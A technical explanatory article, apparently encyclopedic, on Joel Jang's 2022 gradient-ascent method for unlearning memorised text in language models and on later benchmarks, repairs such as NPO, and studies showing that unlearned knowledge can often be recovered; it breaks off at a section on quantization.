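# Joel Jang's gradient-ascent unlearning and its later critics

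## Jang's method and the results reported in 2022

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One of the simplest methods for language models is gradient ascent, which runs the ordinary training step in reverse on the text the model should forget. Joel Jang, a researcher at the Korean university KAIST, and six co-authors proposed the method in October 2022. It has since become a standard baseline for evaluating newer methods. The peer-reviewed account is *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* by Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023).

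### Training, memorisation and deletion

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for the models in this section) a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable.

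Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual shape of an email. But the procedure rewards any correct prediction, including one that comes from storing a passage word for word. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, a survey by Saha and Sinha (2025), cites evidence that a model's tendency to regenerate a sequence grows faster than the number of copies in its training data. An attacker can extract a stored passage by supplying its opening and having the model complete it, and this gets easier as models get larger. Models can also reveal private data without an attack. Iruda, a South Korean chatbot, drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

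If someone asks a developer to delete their data, the clean response is to remove the text from the training data and train the model again from scratch. Researchers judge unlearning against this retrained model. Jang and colleagues estimated that retraining would take a single A100, a data-centre chip, roughly 900 days, while their method would take about a thousandth of a day. Requests also arrive one at a time, so a developer who retrained for each one would never finish.

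The forget set is the data that the model should unlearn, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge it should keep. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything outside the forget set.

### Reversing the training step

For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights and p for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the other way, θ ← θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Unlearning changes the sign:

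θ ← θ + η∇L

That is the whole method. Each step makes the target text less probable, and a handful of steps is usually enough.

The formula does not include the retain set, so stopping early is the only way to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Gradient ascent also has no upper limit on the loss, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss towards zero. This is why later researchers associate gradient ascent with catastrophic collapse, a rapid loss of utility that ends in gibberish.

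### When a sequence counts as forgotten

Since everything depends on when to stop, Jang and colleagues needed a test for forgetting. They used two measures.

Extraction likelihood (EL) simulates an attacker who knows the start of the text. The model receives a prefix of the sequence and continues it, always choosing the most probable next token. The score for that prefix is the share of n-token runs in the model's continuation that also occur in the true continuation. EL is the average score over prefixes of every length from zero to T − n − 1 tokens, where T is the sequence's length in tokens.

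For example, the sequence "Bob lives at 12 Elm Street" has six tokens if each word counts as one, and with n = 2 there are four prefixes to test. If the model's continuations of an empty prompt, "Bob" and "Bob lives" contain no matching pair of tokens, those prefixes each score 0. If it continues "Bob lives at" with "12 Elm Road", one of the two pairs in that continuation, "12 Elm", is in the original, so the score is 1/2. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/2) / 4, or 12.5%. The experiments used n = 10, written EL10, which counts only exact runs of ten tokens.

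Memorization accuracy (MA) is more lenient. The model receives the true text up to each position, and MA is the share of positions where its top choice is the correct next token. In the example, the model fails to predict "lives" after "Bob", then predicts "in" instead of "at". It gets "12" and "Elm" right, then wrongly predicts "Road". Two of the five predictions are correct, so the MA is 40%.

Some of any text is predictable, so neither EL10 nor MA should be zero for text that a model has never seen. Jang and his colleagues therefore ran each model on 10,000 unseen sequences and used the average scores as thresholds. For their largest model, these were 5.53% for EL10 and 34.02% for MA. They counted a sequence as forgotten once both of its scores were at or below the thresholds. When forgetting a batch, they applied this rule to the batch average, so an individual sequence could still exceed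 a threshold.

This stopping rule is sensible, but it only roughly approximates a retrained model because it sets a maximum for MA and no minimum. In one run, in which the largest model had a single sequence to forget, MA ended at 3.0%. A model that had never seen the text would probably get about a third of the tokens right, so the unlearned model seems to have been trained to avoid the correct tokens.

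### The main results

Jang's team tested three versions of GPT-Neo, an openly available model family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. These were small even for 2022. The forget set came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public collection of 15,000 sequences from GPT-Neo's training corpus, the Pile. In the main experiment, the team drew 32 sequences of 200 tokens, unlearned them together until they passed the test, and repeated this with five random draws. They measured utility on nine classification benchmarks, where the model mostly picks among given answers, and four dialogue tasks, where it has to write a reply. The dialogue score, F1, measures word overlap with a reference reply.

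The table gives the averages that Jang and colleagues report before and after unlearning. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Model | EL10 (%) | MA (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.83 → 577.56 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.46 → 15.83 |
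| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.44 → 17.93 |

The method became well known because of the results in the bottom row. Before unlearning, the 2.7B model could reproduce most of the target text. After about eleven updates, its scores on that text were below the level for unseen text on both measures, with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

Jang's method also compared well with the alternatives. OPT, a model family whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, still had an EL10 of 25.6% on the same sequences at the 2.7B size. This is not a clean test of deduplication, since OPT's training data differed in other ways too. Another approach, which blends the model's output probabilities with a uniform distribution and leaves the weights unchanged, brought EL10 to zero but cut the 2.7B model's dialogue score from 11.5 to 6.9.

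Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2023) note in a follow-up paper from the same group, *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*, that the sequences in the forget set are easy to extract mainly because the corpus contains so many copies of them. The published examples include a software licence and a publisher's list of office addresses. Suppressing such boilerplate is a different task from removing what a model knows about a private person who appears in a few documents under various descriptions, which the 2022 experiments do not test.

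### Warning signs in the same paper

The top and bottom rows of the table differ greatly. The 125M model lost nearly three quarters of its dialogue score, and in one of the five runs it scored zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text was 577.56, equivalent to choosing at random among about 578 tokens. The 1.3B model's dialogue score fell by a quarter, but its classification accuracy barely moved, so the classification benchmarks alone would not have shown the damage.

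In an appendix, Jang and colleagues suggest that perplexity rises because gradient ascent spreads the model's predicted probability more evenly over the vocabulary. The most probable token often stays the same, so benchmark answers hardly change. For this reason they did not use perplexity as a main measure of utility. The explanation is plausible for the 2.7B model but does not work for the 125M model, whose replies clearly changed. They left the effect on the model's internal representations to future work.

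The amount of text to be forgotten also affected the results. When Jang's team tried to remove 128 sequences at once, every model got worse. Averaged over five runs, classification accuracy fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for the 125M model, from 49.8% to 44.1% for the 1.3B model and from 52.3% to 44.4% for the 2.7B model. The 2.7B model's final accuracy ranged from 34.8% to 50.2%, depending on which sequences were chosen. In the worst run, its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 62.2% to 0.4%.

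Splitting the same 128 sequences into four chunks of 32 and unlearning them in succession avoided nearly all of this. Later chunks took only one or two passes, and earlier ones stayed forgotten. Jang and his colleagues concluded that a developer could keep applying the method as requests came in, but later tests at larger scale contradicted this. The 2022 evidence was also weaker than it looked, because the reported utility is average accuracy on the nine classification benchmarks, which had already missed the 1.3B model's trouble with dialogue. Jang's team also suspected that later chunks went quickly because the sequences resembled one another.

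Unlearning structured text, such as code and address lists, generally damaged the model less than unlearning prose. With the 1.3B model and eight sequences at a time, ten passes over lists of Enron email addresses lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while ten passes over patent descriptions lowered it by 4.5. Court opinions were harder to forget, and after ten passes their EL10 was still 12.1%, about twice the threshold. Changing the learning rate did not remove the trade-off. Higher rates made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, and lower ones failed to reach the threshold within ten passes.

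Jang and colleagues also claim that unlearning can improve a model, pointing to gains on LAMBADA of 8 to 10 percentage points at each model size. These gains are from the best individual runs. The 125M model's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.6% with one random draw of 32 sequences, but fell to 2.6% with another draw of the same size. I would not read much into the best runs when results vary this much.

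### Stated limits and later versions

Jang and his colleagues acknowledged that their forgetting threshold depends on which unseen text they use to set it. They called varying the length of the prefix a "naïve" way to vary the strength of an attack, and said real attacks may be more complicated. They could not compare their method with a model trained under differential privacy, which mathematically bounds the influence of any one training example, because no such model was openly available and training one was too expensive. They did not test whether the forgotten text could come back after further training, a question that later researchers studied.

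The version presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2023 kept the loss and the figures but toned down some of the claims. Jang and colleagues removed from the abstract a statement that unlearning sometimes substantially improves a model, though it remains in the paper's list of contributions. In an early draft, which discussed only the classification benchmarks in its main results, they said both larger models kept most of their abilities. In the published version, they report severe degradation in the 1.3B model's dialogue and say only the 2.7B model kept most of its abilities. They also added as a limitation that work on image models had suggested deleting one person's data can weaken the privacy of others. Later papers did not always repeat these qualifications. Saha and Sinha, writing in 2025, mention the risk to other people but still describe the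 harm to performance as minimal or negligible.

In June 2023, Jang was joint first author of the follow-up paper, which used gradient ascent to pursue the unexpected gains. Yoon and colleagues applied up to 15 steps of ascent to OPT models, using one random text per run and 300 runs for each of three model sizes. They stopped at 15 because preliminary experiments showed that more steps mostly made the models worse. The best versions of the 2.7B model averaged 14.7 on dialogue tasks, up from 13.8, but the team had picked those versions by their validation scores. On classification tasks, the typical run made the 350M and 2.7B models slightly worse. The most reliable gains came from ascent on computer code, which OPT's developers had not deliberately included in its training data, so the benefit apparently does not depend on forgetting memorised text. In the 2022 work, the 125M GPT-Neo model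 had needed 17 steps on average to forget its 32 sequences, though the step counts are not directly comparable because the models and settings differ.

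## Why gradient ascent damages the model, and attempts to repair it

Jang and colleagues never compared an unlearned model with a retrained one, because retraining would have taken years of computing. In 2024 two research groups made the comparison with less computing. They fine-tuned a model on new text and made it forget part of that text, then repeated the short fine-tuning run without that part to get a retrained model. Neither group found that gradient ascent could make the unlearned model match the retrained one and still keep its utility.

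### Invented authors: the TOFU benchmark

In *TOFU* (January 2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors do not exist, the models can only know about them from this fine-tuning. The forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, or 2, 10 and 20 people.

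To measure utility, they ask the model about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. Each subject gets three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and how strongly the model favours a true answer over false ones. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which one very low score can drag down. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

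The forgetting test starts with a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set. This is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one, with both adjusted for length. If an invented author writes historical fiction, a false answer might name romance. A model that remembers the author has a low ratio. Maini's team used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models. They use the test's p-value as the score for forget quality. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were the same. A p-value below 0.05 means the test can tell the models apart, while a higher one means only that it found no difference.

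Maini and colleagues tried plain gradient ascent, two variants that also train on the retain set, and a method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know". On the 1% set, utility looked stable, but no method reached 0.05 after ten passes over the data. On the larger sets, the models forgot more convincingly in some runs, but all four methods severely reduced utility, and models began to write gibberish after as few as two passes. When Llama unlearned 5% of the authors with one of the retain-set variants, its answers also got much worse on the other invented authors, somewhat worse on real authors and hardly worse on world facts.

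Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, reran the benchmark and found that some existing methods did pass a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% set. They plotted each method at its best point, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. On the 5% and 10% sets it never reached 0.05.

They called this pattern, in which utility also drops to zero, catastrophic collapse. Forget quality falls even though the model can no longer answer anything, because the score measures resemblance to the retrained model, which still writes fluent English and guesses at answers it does not know.

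### News and novels: the MUSE benchmark

TOFU's forget sets are short answers about fictional people. In July 2024, Lee, Huang and colleagues used real text in *MUSE*, with 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles and 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each and tested eight unlearning methods against six criteria.

Three criteria reflect what a data owner would want. The model should not continue passages word for word, be able to answer questions about their content, or reveal that they were in the training data. The other three matter to the company running the model. The model should remain useful on the retain set, handle large forget sets, and handle one request after another.

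The privacy criterion uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's loss on a text whether the model trained on it. Lee and colleagues ran the attack on forget-set texts and on similar texts that the model had never seen. They summarised its success as an AUC, a number between 0 and 1 where 0.5 means that the attack cannot separate the two groups. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

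PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

On news, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 and the original model's was close to 0, which gives the original a score of −99.8%. A large negative score means the text still looks like training data, while a large positive score means unlearning went too far and made the loss abnormally high, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. Lee's team counted any score between −5% and 5% as a success.

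On news, plain gradient ascent reduced both memorisation scores to 0.0, from 58.4 for word-for-word continuation and 63.9 for questions. Utility also fell from 55.2 to 0.0. The retrained model scored 20.8, 33.1 and 55.0 on the same three measures, so a model not trained on the articles still gets some of the answers right. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent again scored zero on all three. Gradient ascent's leakage score on news was 5.2%, the closest to zero of the eight methods, but this is probably because the model had collapsed. When a model assigns about equally low probability to all text, the attack has little information to use. On the books, the leakage score was −25.0%.

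Lee's team then enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens and found that utility fell as the set grew. They also split this set into four requests of about 0.8 million tokens each and unlearned them one at a time. Utility tended to fall significantly with each request, which contradicts Jang's conclusion that a developer could keep applying the method as requests arrive.

However, each MUSE request was about 125 times as large as one of Jang's chunks, which were 6,400 tokens each. Under plain gradient ascent, the model had also lost all its utility by the end of the first request, so the later requests only add information about the modified versions of the method that left the model with some utility. MUSE shows that Jang's result does not extend to large requests, but it did not retest small ones.

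### Why the damage does not stop

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, trace the problem to the derivative of this function. If p is the probability of the target token and y is its logit, then

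∂ log p / ∂y = 1 − p

Ordinary training raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so training slows down as p approaches 1.

Gradient ascent applies the same push downwards, with a strength of 0.1 at p = 0.9, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The push is therefore weakest while the model can still reproduce the text and almost at full strength once it no longer can. Because the loss has no upper limit, training has no natural stopping point.

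Gradient ascent damages the model because the model computes all its logits from shared weights. Each further update to lower the probability of the forgotten text therefore also changes its predictions for everything else. If each token had its own weights, lowering a token's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million would do little harm.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect. They estimated how much each update would harm the model's performance on other data by taking the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning objective and the loss on that data. With Llama-2-7B and the 5% TOFU set, the estimated harm closely followed the estimated forgetting and was about as large or larger. Most of the harm came between updates 20 and 40 of about 60, and it was greatest in the model's early layers.

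The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, and Wang's team attribute the damage to this factor, which grows from 1.1 at p = 0.9 to 100 at p = 0.01. Their explanation agrees with the first account, because the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and multiplying by 1/p leaves 1 − p.

The TOFU results of Cha and colleagues show the overshoot. In one set of runs with Phi-1.5, the average truth ratio on the 10% forget set was 0.48 before unlearning, and the target, set by the retrained model, was 0.63. Gradient ascent raised the ratio to 0.76 and left utility at zero.

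### Slowing the ascent

Zhang and colleagues proposed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) as a replacement for the gradient-ascent loss. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected ones. If π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, and π_ref is the original model's probability, the loss for that answer is

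(2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before, W is about 0.02 and the answer has almost no further effect on the model's weights. This happens early because π is the probability of the whole answer. A 50-token answer reaches that ratio when each of its tokens has lost about 9% of its probability. With a smaller β, W falls more slowly. At β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 at the same ratio, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

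Zhang's team proved that the model's distance from the original grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent, but logarithmically under NPO. Going from 10 updates to 1,000 multiplies a linear distance by 100 and a logarithmic one by roughly 3. The proof covers logistic regression, a simple model with two possible outputs, and assumes that the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another and no more numerous than the model's input features. Language models don't obviously meet either condition, so the theorem supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that NPO slows the drift in them.

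An older repair adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model continues to train on what it should keep while it unlearns the rest. A variant penalises changes in the model's predictions on retain-set text, using the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Both repairs need a suitable retain set, and neither limits the ascent term.

On TOFU, NPO with a retain-set loss was the only method in Zhang's comparison that passed the 0.05 threshold on the 10% set while keeping most of the model's utility. The retain-set loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang's team suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a retrained model would. After they tuned the weight on the retain-set loss, the combination also passed the threshold for forgetting 50% and 90% of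 the authors.

The results on MUSE's news articles were much less favourable. The table gives the scores Lee and colleagues report. A good method's scores should be close to those in the second row.

| Method | Word-for-word memorisation | Knowledge of the articles | Privacy leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
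| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain-set loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain-set loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

Without a retain set, NPO made the model collapse just as gradient ascent did. With the retain-set loss, the model kept about three quarters of its utility, but it could still answer most of the questions about the articles that it had been able to answer before unlearning. The KL penalty protected utility best, but it was still almost as easy as before unlearning to tell that the articles had been in the training data.

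Cha and colleagues replaced the unbounded loss with one that always lies between 0 and 2. Two of them, Sungmin Cha and Moontae Lee, had also worked on Jang's paper. Their inverted hinge loss is 1 + p − q, where p is the probability of the target token and q is the probability of the most likely alternative. Reducing this loss moves probability from the target to that one alternative. The size of the gradient on the target's logit is p(1 − p + q), which is about 0.016 when p = 0.01 and q = 0.6, compared with 0.99 under gradient ascent.

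They tested the loss on Jang's own task, with the same GPT-Neo models, sets of 32 sequences and stopping rule. Gradient ascent had damaged the 125M model most. Its dialogue score was 9.4 before unlearning and 2.6 after plain gradient ascent. With an added retain-set loss the score after unlearning was 5.9, and with both the bounded loss and the retain-set loss it was 10.3. On TOFU, the bounded loss protected utility but did not reproduce the retrained model. In the Phi-1.5 runs on the 10% set, utility stayed at 0.51, against 0.52 for the retrained model, but the p-value for forget quality stayed below 10⁻¹¹.

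### Whether the benchmarks were fair

A defender of gradient ascent can point out that Jang proposed it for small requests and told developers when to stop. Maini and colleagues ran it for a fixed five passes. Lee and colleagues stopped a run once utility fell below the retrained model's, but they checked only at the end of each pass. At their batch size, one pass over the news articles took about a dozen updates. The model had collapsed by the first check, so they would have missed any better model from a few updates earlier. Their utility score of 0.0 therefore comes from a run that went on too long, and it may not be the best the method could do. Wang and colleagues also found that with tight control over the extent of unlearning, even the original method can do more good than harm.

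The forget-quality test is also stricter on large sets, because more questions make it easier to detect a given difference. Before any unlearning, Phi-1.5 had a p-value of about 0.003 on the 1% set, which has 40 questions, and about 10⁻¹⁷ on the 10% set, which has 400. The larger number of questions makes forgetting more authors look harder than it is, but it does not explain the loss of utility.

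The defence is weaker on when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern. On the larger TOFU sets even the best checkpoint failed, although they checked those runs only once per pass and could have missed a brief peak. Jang's stopping rule does not need a retrained model, but it cannot detect when training has gone too far, and it did not prevent the damage in Jang's own experiments.

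None of these three teams ran gradient ascent with Jang's rule on TOFU or MUSE, so their results don't show how well it would do there. The test by Cha's team came closest to Jang's conditions, and even there, adding a retain-set loss improved the dialogue scores at all three model sizes.

### The method's standing since 2025

Researchers still use gradient ascent as a baseline and as a component of other methods. Wang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, adding a KL penalty for stability. On the 1% set it passed the forget-quality test with a p-value of about 0.58, though Llama's utility fell from 0.63 to 0.54. On the 5% and 10% sets, utility was zero for both Llama and Phi-1.5.

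Their repair multiplies each token's contribution by p^α, so that a token counts for less as the model forgets it. With this change and the same KL penalty, Llama's utility on the 10% set was 0.62, almost the same as before unlearning. The model still failed the forget-quality test on that set (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). It could also reproduce less about the authors it was meant to keep. A separate measure of this fell from 0.83 to 0.66, a loss the utility score barely reflected. Wang's team argue that removing as much of the target knowledge as possible is a more practical goal than imitating a retrained model, and their version does well by that standard.

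Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, propose to do without ascent during training. They first train the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty to hold its other predictions steady. They then start from the original weights θ and move in the opposite direction:

θ_forget = θ + α(θ − θ_memorised)

If memorising raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and α is 4, the final weight is 1.6. For a single plain gradient step, this is the same as gradient ascent with a learning rate α times as large. Over many steps the two methods give different results, because the updates in the memorising phase shrink as p approaches 1. Huang's team prove that, under certain assumptions, the memorising phase converges without collapse. The proof does not cover the reversed model, and they found that extreme values of α reduce that model's utility, though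 less than a collapse would.

On TOFU with Llama, the best version of the new method had a forget quality of 0.068, just above the passing threshold, and a utility of 0.65. Gradient ascent failed with a forget quality of 0.014, but its utility was 0.633, close to the original model's 0.635. The two methods differed more clearly on the retain set, where word overlap with the correct answers was 0.98 for the new method and 0.90 for gradient ascent.

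## Whether the forgotten knowledge is still in the weights

An unlearned model could match a retrained model's outputs perfectly on TOFU or MUSE and still have the forgotten information in its weights. Gradient ascent can make a text improbable without erasing what the network has stored about it. Since 2024, several groups have looked for leftover information and found a good deal of it in most of their experiments.

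### Suppression and removal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and produces probabilities only at the last step, so a small change near the end can keep a fact out of the output even if earlier layers still hold it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that small weight changes, especially in the final layers, can sharply reduce accuracy while the model's deeper representations stay intact. The gradient-ascent loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it does not favor erasing a fact over blocking it if both change those probabilities equally.

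Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) if the final weights would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, had the true answer been 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer must be zero:

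I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Lowering the probability of the true answer too far also fails this standard. If the true answer is 1948 and a model assigns it a far lower probability than 1949, the weights still depend on the true answer, and anyone who knows about the unlearning can work it out. Jang's run with a single sequence probably failed this way.

### What would count as evidence

One test is relearning, in which researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on the forgotten text and check whether it can reproduce it. Success proves little by itself, because any model can learn a text it has never seen. Researchers can get better evidence by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. They can also fine-tune a model that was retrained without the text and compare how fast the two models learn it. If the unlearned model learns faster,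 its weights probably still hold some information about the text.

Probes need a similar control. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and with enough training it can learn the answers itself. Its accuracy therefore means little unless researchers also probe a model that never saw the data. Probes can also miss information. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on models unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts the activations for forget-set text, even though other tests recover the knowledge from those models.

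A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one under any of these designs, since a different test might still find the information.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared an unlearned model with one that had never been trained on the forgotten data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean about as well as a model can. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

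They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same outputs, and it relearned about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before the test, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from its old weights. This experiment did not use gradient ascent, but a model they trained using ascent with a retain-set loss also relearned quickly.

Deletion requests usually concern particular facts rather than a whole language like Korean. Deeb and Roger tested the unlearning of facts in Llama 3 8B. In each dataset, they had the model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. They compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with a retain-set loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided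 by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Guessing among four answers would explain some of that rate, but not most of it. Plain gradient ascent appears only in an appendix, where retraining also often recovered the facts.

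The result was different for random birthdays, which the model had recently learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there may have been little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, TOFU and MUSE, which also add the target knowledge by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for the pretraining text that Jang's team targeted. Small errors in the dataset can also change the test's result. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different dates, and with that version Deeb and Roger did recover the information.

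They also checked that the test can find hidden knowledge when it is certainly there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested plain gradient ascent. They had Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on material that covered the same authors but left out one book by each. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. More ascent made the titles harder to recover, but on this forget set it also destroys the model's utility.

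An artificial example from the same paper suggests that knowledge returns more easily if it appeared more often in the original training data. Hu's team trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", had it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Jang's target sequences had many copies in the training data, so they might be unusually easy to bring back, but Hu's team did not test them.

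### How much of the recovery is new learning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some relearning tests teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. Their unlearning experiments used RMU and NPO, so they did not measure how much this problem affects results for gradient ascent.

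The objection is serious for studies that use TOFU. In July 2026, Yin, Liu and colleagues reported in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that fine-tuning on twenty forget-set examples substantially restored answers to other forget-set questions for all fourteen methods they compared. They treated plain gradient ascent separately because it collapses. Some of the recovery could be new learning of the kind Feng's team describe.

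This objection is weaker against the other experiments. Lee, Foote and colleagues had a control model that never saw Korean, and Deeb and Roger's control for the birthdays scored close to chance. Hu's team asked for exact book titles, which are much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer, and checked that the titles could not be inferred from the relearning text alone.

Papers also disagree about why fine-tuning on loosely related text restores forgotten knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* attributes the effect to related content, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topic plays a limited role and that shared sentence structure is the main cause. On the second account, fine-tuning may restore the facts largely by undoing a general tendency not to complete sentences of a certain form.

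### Evidence from the model's activations

Xu and colleagues examined the internals of models before and after relearning. They gave Yi-6B 100 consecutive unlearning requests, using scientific abstracts and code, and compared several methods, including plain gradient ascent. To measure internal change, they took the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most and calculated how far the activations had moved in the plane those directions define, averaged over the layers.

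At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, plain gradient ascent cut accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. The model seemed ruined, but its activations had moved only 11.5 units. After brief fine-tuning on the forget set, they were 1.4 units from their original position, and accuracy was back to 80.0% on the forget set and 65.0% on the retain set. The recovery on the forget set could be new learning, but the fine-tuning data did not include the retain set, so most of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

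With a learning rate six times as high, the activations moved 133 units and both accuracies fell to zero. The same fine-tuning restored them only to about 2%. Gradient ascent can therefore do lasting damage, but in this run it destroyed the rest of the model's abilities along with the targeted knowledge.

These distances measure how far a model has moved from the original, but similar activations alone don't show that the forgotten text is still in the weights. A model retrained without that text would probably resemble the original too, since the two would share most of their training data.

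Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tried a more direct test, altering a model's activations while it answers. This involves no training, so it cannot teach the model the facts. When they used plain gradient ascent to make Llama-3-8B unlearn 30 well-known people, the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.79 to 0.27. Altering the activations raised it to 0.54. The gain on TOFU's 1% set was smaller, from 0.50 to 0.59, and is based on 16 questions. With Phi-3-mini, gradient ascent had not lowered the score, so there was nothing to recover.

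### Recovery by rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, a step known as quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. In the simplest version, N-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

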